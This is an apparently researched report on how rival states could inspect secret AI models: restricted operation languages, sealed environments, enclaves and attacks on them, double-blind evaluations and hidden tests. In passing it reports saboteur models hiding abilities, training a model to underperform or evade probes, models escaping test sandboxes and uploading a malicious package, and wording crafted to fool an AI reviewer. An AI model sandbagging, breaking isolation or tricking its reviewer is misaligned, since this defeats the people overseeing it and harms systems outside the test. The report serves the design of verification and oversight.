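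To save output budget, an owner would want to return only the average score, which here would have missed two of the three saboteurs. Returning the worst score might have worked better, but the benign models also produced some alarming transcripts, so someone had to read the transcripts. These saboteurs did not try to hide, which should have made them easier to catch than a model built to deceive an inspector. But the benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, and Treutlein and colleagues note that the average scores would have been enough if the benign models had behaved as well as the released ones.

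### Adding operations by agreement

An owner who favours a restricted language can reply that most published methods need very little access to the model. All five activation tools in AuditBench work at a single layer of the target, where they read activations or add a list of numbers to them. The rest of the work happens afterwards, in other networks or in ordinary text. NNsight's 217 operations in 2025 covered much more than this. The two states could start with a modest list of operations and add to it when the inspector showed a need.

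Some additions to the language would help the owner too. The software library *graphpatch 0.1.0* includes an operation that adds a list of numbers to a chosen activation. Its documentation shows how a researcher can search for the list that best produces some behaviour by running the model, measuring the error, using the gradient to adjust the list, and repeating. This loop is ordinary Python outside the operation. If an inspector ran the loop from its own side, the owner would have to send back a gradient at every step. For a layer 4,096 numbers wide, 500 steps would release about 4 MB, and gradients can reveal weights. If the language included a capped "repeat" operation, the whole search could run on the owner's site, and only the final score would leave.

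The inspector could propose an operation by submitting its code with a short description, and both sides could try it on an open-weight model before the owner reviewed it for the permitted list. General requests would work better than specific ones because they reveal less about the inspector's tests. "Repeat up to 1,000 times" is useful in dozens of tests, while "measure how strongly layer 40 responds to virology terms" reveals the purpose of the test. Ideally, the inspector would make its general requests long before an inspection.

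The states would also have to decide when to stop adding features to the language. Each addition creates another case that the owner's checker could handle incorrectly, as the Linux developers found. Loops and storage both need caps, because without caps the language could express anything that Python can, and the owner would again have to check arbitrary programs.

Delay is harder to fix. An owner with something to hide could spend months raising technical-sounding objections to a new operation. A deadline would limit this, but an operation approved in six weeks is little use to an inspector who finds something odd on the second day of a two-week visit. The inspector could still rearrange the existing operations to run many tests, including the noise test from the auditing game. But the inspector could not build a new computer environment for the model to work in, and Oak hid its ability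 only on tasks that needed such an environment.

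## Running unrestricted inspector code in a sealed environment

If the owner doesn't check the inspector's code, the inspector can build whatever it needs, including a new computer environment for a model like Oak. The owner then has to make sure that only an approved answer can leave the machine, whatever the code does there. The owner doesn't have to predict what a program will do, but the sealed environment has to contain any program a rival state might write.

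### Research systems that trust their users

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe Garçon, the tool Anthropic's staff used to study the company's own models. A researcher starts a server that holds a model, connects to it, and attaches a function, which can contain any Python code, to a named point inside the model. When the computation reaches that point, the server runs the function, which can record or replace the activations.

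Elhage and colleagues wanted this freedom partly because it reduces data transfer. To learn what a neuron responds to, a researcher might run millions of passages through the model and look for the tokens that activate it most. A function on the server can keep a running list of the top ten tokens and return only that list. Returning every activation would be orders of magnitude slower.

Garçon's users could retrieve any of the model's weight matrices with a single command, and staff could also download them from storage. According to Elhage and colleagues, several people could share a server, which kept separate records for each connection. Sharing a server this way is reasonable among coworkers, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it unsafe. One user's function could, for example, alter the activations in another user's experiment.

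NDIF faced the same problem once NNsight users began to send ordinary Python. According to the documentation for its November 2026 server software, a new installation normally trusts every request and runs the submitted code in the same process as the model, which also holds the weights. NDIF intends this default for people who run a server for themselves, and tells them to set up authentication before anyone else can connect. The server can also start a fresh process for each untrusted request, but two of the three standard ways to install it leave this feature off. Even when it is on, NDIF calls it "process separation, not a security boundary".

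### Four layers of isolation

An owner can add stronger layers around the code. Each one stops a different kind of attack, and each requires trust in different people.

| Layer | What it stops | Whom one has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Code that tries to read another program's memory | The authors of the operating system |
| Virtual machine | Code that takes over its own operating system | The authors of the hypervisor, and whoever configures the network |
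| Enclave with attestation | An operator who uses software to spy on the code | The chipmaker, and whoever has physical control of the machine |
| Isolated building | Code that has escaped from its machine and tries to reach the outside world | The guards, and whoever carries results out |

An operating system gives each process its own region of memory and blocks it from reading another's. Without this separation, a few lines of Python could find the weights in memory and copy them. But all processes on a machine share one kernel, so a kernel bug like those in eBPF may let code in one process read another's memory. The inspector's code also needs activations, and the inputs and outputs of a linear layer are enough to work out its weights. The model's owner would be wise to assume that the code can obtain the weights, and to focus on preventing it from sending them anywhere.

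A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor divides the real machine's processors and memory among several virtual machines. Code that takes complete control of its own operating system still has to break through the hypervisor to reach the rest of the machine. The software company Docker runs AI agents in virtual machines and lets them have administrator rights inside because it relies on the hypervisor to contain them. An inspector with the same rights could install whatever tools a long agent task required.

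Virtual machines often have openings that make them convenient to use. Docker's virtual machines can share a folder with the host computer, and code inside them can write text to the host's clipboard, so Docker advises users to check the clipboard after running untrusted code. Dreadnode's *Sandbox isolation and network access* warns that isolating a computation does not isolate its network connection. Code in some of Dreadnode's virtual machines cannot read the memory of neighbouring machines but can still contact public websites. An owner would have to find and close every such opening.

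The last layer is a room or building with no network connection to the outside. Code that has defeated the hypervisor can still send the weights out only through the approved route, which could be a person with a printed answer or a cable that hardware limits to a very low speed. Guards would have to search people for storage devices, and engineers would have to consider radio signals and other emissions from the machines. The owner should test a copy of the model and destroy it afterward, so that any sabotage ends with the test. The machines should stay in the building until the owner has wiped or destroyed them, in case the code has hidden data on them for someone to collect later.

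### What an enclave hides, and from whom

A virtual machine protects the operator from the code inside it. An enclave also protects that code from the operator, because the processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the operator's software never has. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how NVIDIA extends this protection to the graphics processors that run AI models and to the links between them. The encryption covers the weights, activations, prompts and generated text.

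Someone far away can check what an enclave is running through attestation, which has four steps:

1. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. This is a number of fixed length that changes completely if even one character of the software changes.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key, which the chipmaker has certified.
3. The remote party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed software.
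4. If they match, the remote party sends its secrets, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the enclaves in AMD's server processors, explains that attestation proves what code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct. A program with a planted flaw would therefore still pass the check.

Users of these enclaves also have to trust that AMD has not built a back door into the chip, keeps its root keys secret, writes firmware without exploitable flaws and supplies genuine certificates. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies, so a Chinese inspector using an enclave to hide its questions from an American owner would have to trust a company under the jurisdiction of the owner's government.

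When an inspection takes place on the owner's site, the enclave mainly benefits the inspector. The inspector can use it to keep its code and questions private, at least in principle. The owner already has the weights, so it would need to protect them only if the test ran on someone else's machine.

An enclave can make it harder for the owner to check whether the inspector's code is leaking the weights. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the results leave through a secure tunnel or in encrypted form, so the owner could count the bytes but not read them. An encrypted "yes" typically takes up at least 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The answer needs only one of those bits, and the owner could not tell whether the other 127 contained part of the weights.

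One solution is to pass the output of the inspector's code through a small program that both sides have agreed on. This program would accept a single answer and release only a "yes" or "no". The owner would have to examine it very carefully, but only once, and attestation could show both sides that the enclave had loaded it. However, the inspector could no longer hide its results from the owner.

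### The 2024 enclave pilot

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a pilot that OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask and colleagues believe it was the first practical test of enclaves between two organisations using NVIDIA's H100, a processor widely used for AI. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for one of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud.

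Each organisation set up a server with its real asset and a mock version, which had the same format but invented contents. A researcher used the mock versions to write the evaluation in Python, with no restrictions on the code or outside packages. The researcher then submitted the code with rules for its inputs, outputs and running conditions.

Both organisations reviewed and signed all the code and could check the enclave's attestation themselves. The servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave over an encrypted channel. After running the evaluation, the enclave sent the result to the researcher, erased the remaining data and shut down.

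The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the assets, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent nearly all the remaining time preparing the computation and agreeing to it, and Trask and colleagues call for research into how to avoid this delay. They also cite a slowdown of less than 5% from the enclave technology, so computing speed is not the main obstacle.

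A real inspection would take much longer to approve than the pilot, which involved a tiny test and two organisations that wanted it to succeed. A rival's program might be thousands of lines long and contain flaws that reviewers would struggle to find. Trask and colleagues also expect new problems with large models, which run on many processors at once, because the timing of messages between processors could reveal details of the design.

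Even connecting the servers required changing firewalls to accept traffic from the other party. A state worried about sabotage might prefer to receive the test on a disk, which it could take into the isolated building and never bring out.

The enclave also left the model's architecture visible to the outside researcher. This did not matter for GPT-2, but Trask and colleagues say that a realistic audit would need to hide some of the architecture. They had placed no limits on the submitted code, but they suggest NNsight, a tool built around intervention graphs, as one way to protect these design secrets. NNsight would not be enough by itself, because the skeleton it gives researchers also reveals the architecture.

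### Approving code with PySyft

The pilot used PySyft, OpenMined's software for giving outsiders controlled access to private data. PySyft also works without an enclave, with the data owner running everything. In OpenMined's tutorial *Part 4*, set in a fictional cancer research centre, the owner reads the researcher's code and runs it on mock data. The owner then runs it on the real data, looks at the result and approves the request so that the researcher can retrieve the answer.

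This order lets the owner see the actual answer before releasing it. But by then the code has already run on the real data, so the final approval doesn't protect the owner's machine. OpenMined tells owners to look for malicious code when they read the program. The trial run adds little protection, because a hostile program could be written to do nothing harmful when it detects a mock. A mock language model with random weights, for example, would write gibberish, which a program could easily detect.

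The nonprofit research group EleutherAI tried this procedure with OpenMined on a private training dataset of more than 200,000 documents. An outside evaluator searched the dataset for mentions of three biological agents. The evaluator could write any code, and EleutherAI reviewed it. The search flagged about 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary.

The search worked much better for some terms than others. For one agent, 79% of the flagged documents were relevant, while for another only 11% were. EleutherAI and OpenMined concluded that evaluators need to measure a test's accuracy before running it remotely, because accuracy is hard to measure on data they cannot see. An inspector would have the same difficulty with a secret model.

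In March 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to do research with OpenMined on evaluations that keep models, data or test questions confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). Other groups tried double-blind evaluations that year, which also aim to hide the test from the model's owner. The organisations in all these projects chose to cooperate.

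### When the owner can open the machine

Neither party had physical control of the enclave in the 2024 pilot, but in an inspection it would probably be in the owner's building, even though it is supposed to keep the owner out.

Enclaves are not designed for this situation, because Intel and AMD both treat attacks that require physical access as outside what their enclaves protect against, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). Earlier work put the cost of equipment to observe a server's memory traffic at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts. They used it to extract secret attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. Two other attacks on enclaves preceded theirs by only a few weeks (The Hacker News, 2025).

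An attacker with such a key can produce a valid attestation for an enclave that does not exist. Chuang and colleagues ran AI software with no enclave protection and still passed both NVIDIA's and Intel's checks. An inspector deceived this way would see a correct signature and send its code and questions, which the owner could then read.

Schneier notes that the attacker must also compromise the core of the machine's operating system. This requirement would stop many thieves, but not an owner who already controls both the operating system and the hardware. Intel has indicated that a software update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors, and Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

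Some attacks do not require opening the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how an attacker could use software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP. That secret is supposed to prevent a machine with old, vulnerable firmware from passing as an updated one. The result covers only that generation, so newer processors may be safer. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) point out that the operator of an Intel machine cannot directly read a protected virtual machine's memory but still shares physical hardware with it.

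Most proposed remedies try to establish who has the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that an attestation does not show that the machine is somewhere safe from physical attack, and proposes that the cloud company sign a second statement, which the user can match with the enclave's attestation. In *TEE Anchor* (2026), a trusted organisation endorses the machines it manages, and the scheme assumes that attackers cannot reach them.

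These schemes make sense for a customer who trusts a large cloud company more than an unknown operator. They would not help an inspector if only the machine's owner could endorse it. The two states would need to keep the machine somewhere neither could open it unobserved. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of AI models, doesn't remove this need because it explicitly excludes physical attacks.

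These attacks are much less dangerous to an owner that keeps the model on its own machines. If it sent the weights to an enclave in the inspector's country, the inspector could attack the hardware.

The inspector might face a similar danger if it wanted an AI agent, like the one in AuditBench, to investigate the model from inside the sealed environment. It would have to put the agent's weights on the owner's machine, where the enclave might be their only protection. So the inspector would probably use an openly published model, even if its best private model could do the job better.

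### When the code attacks the walls

The inspector's code might be designed to break out of the sealed environment, and AI systems can now help write such code. In a test reported in the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network that had been security-reviewed and had no deliberately planted way in. It succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No security staff were watching the network, the model's cyber safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

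A company network has many machines and services to attack, while a sealed environment can have very few. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a more directly relevant case, in which several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment (mentioned in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Still, AI systems don't break into everything. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than GPT-6.2 Astra, on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for its predecessor, but none in the most difficult category (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

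The owner can use the same AI systems to attack its own sealed environment before the inspector arrives. This seems more promising than using them to review the inspector's code, because each new test requires a new review, while the same environment can be used for many tests. The owner could therefore spend months looking for weaknesses, though it would have to repeat the work as AI models improved.

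### When the isolation isn't there

Setup mistakes may be a more common problem than clever attacks. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were doing hacking exercises built by an outside partner and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

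Anthropic did not notice these incidents as they happened. It found three by searching about 141,000 records of earlier tests. That search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August. A search of about 481 million records then found no others of similar severity. Anthropic believes none of the four would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

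These models were trying to complete an exercise, not to steal anything for a rival state. Hostile inspector code could check for a network connection as soon as it started, and would leave no useful record of what it did next. At one gigabit per second, sending a terabyte of weights would take a little over two hours, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

Attestation might not reveal a mistake in the network settings, since it covers only the software in the enclave. A physical gap is easier to check than a setting. The owner could remove the network hardware from the machines and, before each inspection, have its own staff try to send a harmless file out. It could also measure everything that passed through the approved route, using a separate device that the inspector's code could not reach.

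Even if the weights cannot leave the sealed environment, an unrestricted program can examine the whole model, pick out the most valuable design secrets and compress them to fit the output budget. An owner might therefore insist on a smaller budget for a program nobody has read than for a graph it has checked.

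## Reviewing a test without learning what it looks for

An owner who reads a test before running it is safer, but it also finds out what the inspector suspects. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give this conflict a precise form. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_M what it needs to know, and let P_E and R_E be the same for the evaluator. They call it a mutual privacy problem when

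P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅,

meaning that each side needs something the other wants to hide. In an inspection, the inspector needs results that depend on secret weights, and the owner needs to see the instructions that will touch them.

Bucknall and colleagues found that existing arrangements for outside testing rarely protect the evaluator. The team behind ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and withheld its fully private one, because questions to a company's model pass through the company's servers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use such questions to train the model to underperform on those tasks, or to behave safely only on them.

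The damage done when the owner learns what a test looks for depends on whether it had to declare the exact model before seeing the test. If it did, it can't retrain that model in time, but it can still refuse the test, prepare its next model, or work out how much the inspector knows. The last may worry the inspector most, because if a test tries one particular five-word password, the owner learns that somebody has given the password away.

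With either design, the owner can learn what a test looks for by reviewing it, and this problem may be worse with graphs. In graph form, the three-neuron test specifies its layer and three entries in the first two steps, and the owner's checker lists them automatically. An inspector could hide the same test among thousands of irrelevant lines of Python, although a good AI reviewer would probably find it.

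The owner can also experiment on the model. Suppose a graph applies a probe that multiplies the activations of layer 40 by 8,000 numbers and adds up the results. The owner would learn little from reading the numbers, but it can compute the same sum for a million documents of its own and read the ones that score highest. If these are all about evading supervision, the owner knows what the probe detects and can train its next model until the probe no longer responds.

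### The 2026 double-blind evaluations

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests of one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in which the company never saw the questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the usual arrangement to an exam the student has seen beforehand. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran the first test with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute followed with its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

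In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain how they built the scheme. An enclave alone protects one customer from the company that runs the machine. To protect themselves from each other, two customers first check the software's signed fingerprint and agree on what it will do, and only then send in their secrets. Two millionaires could use this method to find out which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances.

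That works if both can read all the software. In a model evaluation they often can't, because the code that runs the model contains trade secrets and the scoring code may reveal what the evaluator is looking for. The scheme lets each party black out portions of its code. A tool checks that the hidden portions call only functions on an agreed list, such as array addition, none of which can send data out of the enclave. So the scheme accepts ordinary code except in the hidden portions, which must use a restricted language.

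A full run has six steps:

1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. The only privilege this brings is the power to switch it off.
2. Both parties check the fingerprint.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, each can supply a mock version of its model or questions.
4. Each uploads its secrets and its code, with any portions blacked out.
5. Each reads what it can of the other's code, receives the tool's confirmation about the rest, and approves.
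6. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to one party or both, as agreed.

The pilot fell short of this in one important way, because AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code. The code relied on proprietary components, and rewriting it with open ones would have taken too much engineering. The tool also could not verify everything AVERI had not read. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing these limits.

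The MLCommons prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and judged them. The evaluators could not see Gemini's weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

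Trask, Messing and colleagues put the slowdown at less than 5%, citing NVIDIA's engineers. As in the 2024 pilot, most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. They give no scores for Gemini, so this pilot established only that two organisations were willing to put real secrets into one enclave and that the test ran.

This case is weaker evidence about rivals. An enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud company and the chipmaker not colluding against the customer. Here Google owned the model, operated the cloud, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its published source and get the same fingerprint, because each build includes private signing keys. AVERI could accept these conditions, but a Chinese inspector testing an American model in the owner's cloud would have much less reason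 to. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2025 that secure methods for basic evaluations were nearly solved in theory, but that existing hardware might not be secure enough for use between states.

Hiding the answers from the owner would also be a problem, because a rival could use its unseen prompts to collect training data for its own model. The owner would know only how many bytes had left. A double-blind inspection would need the small output program described earlier to limit each answer to a yes or no.

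The Gemini tests used prompts and answers, with no access to activations. Enclaves can support such access, but with a larger slowdown than in ordinary use. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports on a trial by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, which ran a tool for reading activations on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. The enclave made these runs 33% to 38% slower, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use. Normally the graphics processor replays a recorded sequence of operations for each token. The tool can't read activations during a replay, so the main processor has to issue every operation separately, and the enclave encrypts each exchange between the two. The tool's own code added only a few percentage points to the slowdown.

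McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves, but a slowdown of a third would hardly matter in an inspection anyway. Controlling what the inspector learns from the activations is harder. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a standard interface that gives evaluators useful signals without the raw weights, along with controls on what information leaves. It describes the enclaves as ready for use and the interface as a design that has yet to be built and tested.

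### An open graph with hidden numbers

A graph divides naturally into operations and the numbers they use. The owner could read and approve the operations while the inspector sends the numbers, encrypted, to an enclave. For a probe, the public part might be:

1. Get the activations of layer 40 at the last token.
2. Multiply them by a hidden list of 8,000 numbers and add up the results.
3. Compare the total with a hidden threshold.
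4. Return yes or no.

The owner still learns which layer the inspector reads, that the test is a weighted sum, and how many prompts it uses. The owner doesn't learn what the probe detects and can't try the probe on its own documents. The inspector also has to hide the prompts, since a thousand questions about viruses would make the purpose obvious.

The inspector could also hide which layer the test uses. If the public graph reads all 80 layers of a model, the hidden list can contain zeros for the 79 unused layers. The list then has 640,000 numbers instead of 8,000, which is still trivial to compute with. But the owner would have to let the test read every layer.

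This works only if the owner can't open the enclave. The owner's machine has to multiply by the hidden numbers, so an owner who can open the enclave can read them.

### When the hidden numbers are a program

Suppose that the inspector wants something more flexible than a weighted sum, and the public graph contains a small neural network with private weights. Take a single neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1:

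y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

If w₁ and w₂ are 1 and b is −1, y is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If w₁ and w₂ are −1 and b is 1, y is 1 only when both inputs are 0. The owner sees the same formula in both cases. The second neuron is a "neither" gate, and engineers can build any logic circuit out of those alone. An owner who approves a network of ten thousand such neurons has approved every circuit that fits into it, without knowing which one the network will run.

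Hidden numbers can be dangerous even without a network. Suppose that the graph lets the inspector write a hidden list x into the input of a linear layer with weights W, multiply the output by a hidden list u, and compare the total with a hidden threshold. The total is

uᵀWx

If x is 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere, and u is 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, this equals the single weight Wᵢⱼ. The same public graph could equally well describe a probe on an edited layer.

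The owner can't check what such a test is for, but it can limit what the test is able to do.

| Limit | What it prevents | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per answer and a cap on the number of answers | Copying the weights | A few chosen weights or design details |
| Only named activations enter the hidden part | Searching the whole model for valuable secrets | Whatever those activations reveal |
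| Nothing hidden feeds back into the model | Reading weights one at a time, as above | Slower deductions from ordinary activations |
| Fixed array sizes and numbers of rounds | Signals in the running time | Errors, unless the owner replaces them with "no result" |
| The enclave erases its memory after each run | Building up a compressed copy over many tests | Plans that the inspector makes between tests |

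The output cap is the main protection for the weights, whatever the hidden network computes. But a few hundred bits can still reveal a design secret, so limiting the inputs matters too. A network that receives one layer's activations has access to far less information than a Python program that can examine the whole model.

The ban on feeding hidden numbers back into the model would seriously limit the inspector. The inspector could not alter activations with a private list of numbers. It also could not use brief retraining, which worked best in the auditing game, unless it showed the owner its training example.

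An owner could also cap the size of the hidden part. A probe's 8,000 numbers take up 16 kilobytes, and a weighted sum with a threshold can't compute "exactly one of these two inputs is 1". A network with a million private weights takes up 2 megabytes, which is enough room for a substantial program. If the hidden part is itself a language model, like an activation oracle, it has billions of weights. The owner might reasonably accept a hidden weighted sum with little scrutiny and treat a large hidden network like unread Python, except that the network can't open a file or a connection.

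That exception holds only if the owner receives nothing but numbers. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports a flaw of this kind in an enclave system that Meta built for WhatsApp. The system loaded a settings file after the processor had taken the software's fingerprint. A malicious insider could have added a setting that made the system load hostile code, and the fingerprint would still have matched. Python's usual format for saved objects can also contain instructions that run when loaded, so the owner should accept only a plain list of numbers of a stated length.

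### Drawing tests from a menu

The two states could agree on a long list of fully public tests and draw a few at random on the day of the inspection, instead of hiding part of each test. The owner would know every test on the list in advance, but not which ones would be drawn.

Suppose that the menu has 100 tests, the draw picks five, and the owner has prepared its model for 90 of them. The chance that all five come from those 90 is

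(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58

so the inspector has a 42% chance of drawing at least one test for which the owner has not prepared. If the owner has prepared for all 100, the chance is zero. The draw therefore helps only when it is expensive to prepare for the whole menu. It doesn't help at all if a password protects the hidden ability and every test simply asks questions, because the model can fail all of them with no preparation for any one in particular.

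Menus of templates work better. Ten templates with four settings each, and ten possible values per setting, give 100,000 tests, but the owner has to review only the ten templates. One template might vary the format of the tool descriptions, which would have given the auditors a chance of finding Oak's indentation by accident. The inspector would still need to have thought of varying the format.

Neither state should control the draw. Each can pick a number from 0 to 99 and send the other a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the number without revealing it. Then both disclose their numbers, add them, and keep the last two digits. If the inspector chose 37 and the owner 88, the sum is 125 and they run test 25. Neither can steer the result, because each commits to its number before seeing the other's. A state that sees the other's number before disclosing its own could work out the result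 and refuse to disclose, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a failed inspection.

### Sealed commitments opened later

The inspector can commit to a whole test in the same way. It sends the fingerprint before the inspection, runs the test in a sealed environment without the owner reading it, and discloses the test months or years later. The owner then computes the disclosed test's fingerprint and confirms that it matches the one sent earlier. The inspector has to mix a long random number into the test before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise, an owner who suspects one of a thousand likely tests could compute all thousand fingerprints and look for a match.

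Before the run, the owner learns only that a test exists and how large an answer it may return. When the inspector discloses the test afterward, the owner learns everything about it and the inspector can't use it again, so the inspector will want to delay disclosure until the owner has retired the model. The commitment also helps the owner, because it prevents the inspector from changing the pass mark after seeing the score.

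Late disclosure can deter abuse but can't undo it. An owner who learns two years later that a test copied the model's weights can't make them secret again. Late disclosure therefore makes sense only where an output cap already prevents such copying and the remaining concern is that a test might cover something outside the agreed subject.

The owner can get some protection in advance by reading a random sample of the tests. The inspector seals 100 tests, and the owner picks 90 at random to read. If all 90 are acceptable, the other ten run unread. If the inspector hid one hostile test among the 100, it has a 10% chance of running unread. If the inspector hid two, the chance that both run unread is below 1%. The owner still learns what kind of test the inspector is using, since the ten probably resemble the 90. The inspector also has to give up nine tests for each one it uses. That may be practical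 if AI systems can write variations of a test, but if the variations are close, reading the 90 reveals what the other ten look for.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a similar procedure with the roles reversed, for checking which computations a state has run. The inspected state records its computations and gives the verifier only signed fingerprints of the records. The verifier can later demand a random subset of the records, which go into a secure evaluation environment. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the American AI safety nonprofit MIRI, also separates recording and committing to evidence from evaluating it. The chips that do the heavy computing then don't all have to be trusted by both states.

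### A reviewer that both sides trust

The owner could let someone else read the test. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarks, includes an option in which a third party receives both the model and the questions. The developer must trust this party with its weights and architecture, and the evaluator must trust it not to leak the questions. An inspection would require less trust in the reviewer, who could read the test without receiving the weights. The owner would learn only whether the reviewer accepted each test.

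Rival states would find it hard to agree on such a reviewer, and a bad choice would leave the inspector more exposed than the owner. The owner still has its output cap if the reviewer passes a hostile test, but the inspector has no comparable protection if the reviewer secretly shows the tests to the owner, and it may never find out.

A program could do part of the review. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Confidential Attestation*, built a public checker of about 2,000 lines that runs inside an enclave and examines secret code. The code's author uses a special compiler that inserts a safety check before each risky operation, such as writing to memory. The checker confirms that these safety checks are present and blocks the code from running if any are missing. The protected programs ran 20% slower on average. In one intended use, which is similar to an inspection, a drug company sends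 a secret algorithm to search patient records on a hospital's own server.

The owner learns from this checker only that the code follows the agreed rules, not what the code is for. The rules cover matters such as where the program may write, so the checker can't distinguish a test for cyberattack skills from a test that measures a trade secret. Liu and colleagues note that the data's owner needs a separate policy on how much information the answers may contain.

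An AI model might be able to review a test without revealing what the test looks for. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) suggest using a capable model as a trusted third party, with fixed limits on its inputs and outputs and no memory from one case to the next. They say this offers weaker guarantees than cryptography because it relies on the model's behavior rather than a mathematical proof.

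*Auditor-in-a-Box* (2026) describes a working prototype that runs an openly published model in an enclave. Both parties sign a plan that states the permitted subject. One party submits a hidden question about the other's data, and the model answers "valid" if the question stays within that subject and "invalid" if it doesn't. Only valid questions run. In the worked example, an AI company may ask only what share of a user's conversations concern work. Separate, ordinary code limits the size of the answer, so if the plan allows one bit, only one bit leaves the enclave even if the model is fooled.

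A state could apply the same idea to hidden tests, and would face the same weakness. Because the reviewing model is public, a hostile inspector can practise on an identical copy until it finds wording that tricks the model into approving a forbidden test. One proposed remedy is to choose at random among several reviewing models, so that the trick has to work on all of them. Another is to let each party add a private filter. Because the other party can't read these filters, the filters may only read the data and return very small answers.

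An inspector whose test the model had wrongly rejected could appeal by submitting a small correction or further evidence, again inside the enclave. A permanent log of every rejection and appeal would expose anyone who kept submitting slightly altered versions in the hope that one would pass. However, the owner would also learn from the log how often the inspector had tried to go beyond the agreed subject, or how often the model had misunderstood it.

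The prototype is not secure enough for real use, because anyone can sign in to the demonstration as both parties and because no determined opponent has tried to break it. An owner would be wise to let the AI reviewer decide which tests are within the agreed subject, and to rely on the fixed output limit to protect the weights.

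## What two distrustful states would each have to accept

Since the late 1980s, arms control researchers have been trying to put a fixed limit on an inspection's answer by building an instrument that measures a secret warhead and displays only whether it passed. Like two states planning a model inspection, they had to choose between letting inspectors measure whatever they liked and limiting them to a few agreed questions.

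### Three questions about plutonium

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faced this choice in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002 (Japan Atomic Energy Agency, 2016). The two countries had plutonium from dismantled weapons and were considering how the IAEA could confirm that the material stayed out of military use. The partners first looked for a technology that would allow unrestricted measurements without revealing secrets, but found none, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Trilateral Initiative*. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) explains that every method they considered could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

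They settled on an information barrier, the kind of instrument in the Underhanded C Contest. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, list three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material?
- Is there more plutonium than an agreed threshold?

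The answers carry at most three bits per container. The IAEA learns far more in its routine plutonium inspections, but the partners considered three bits enough.

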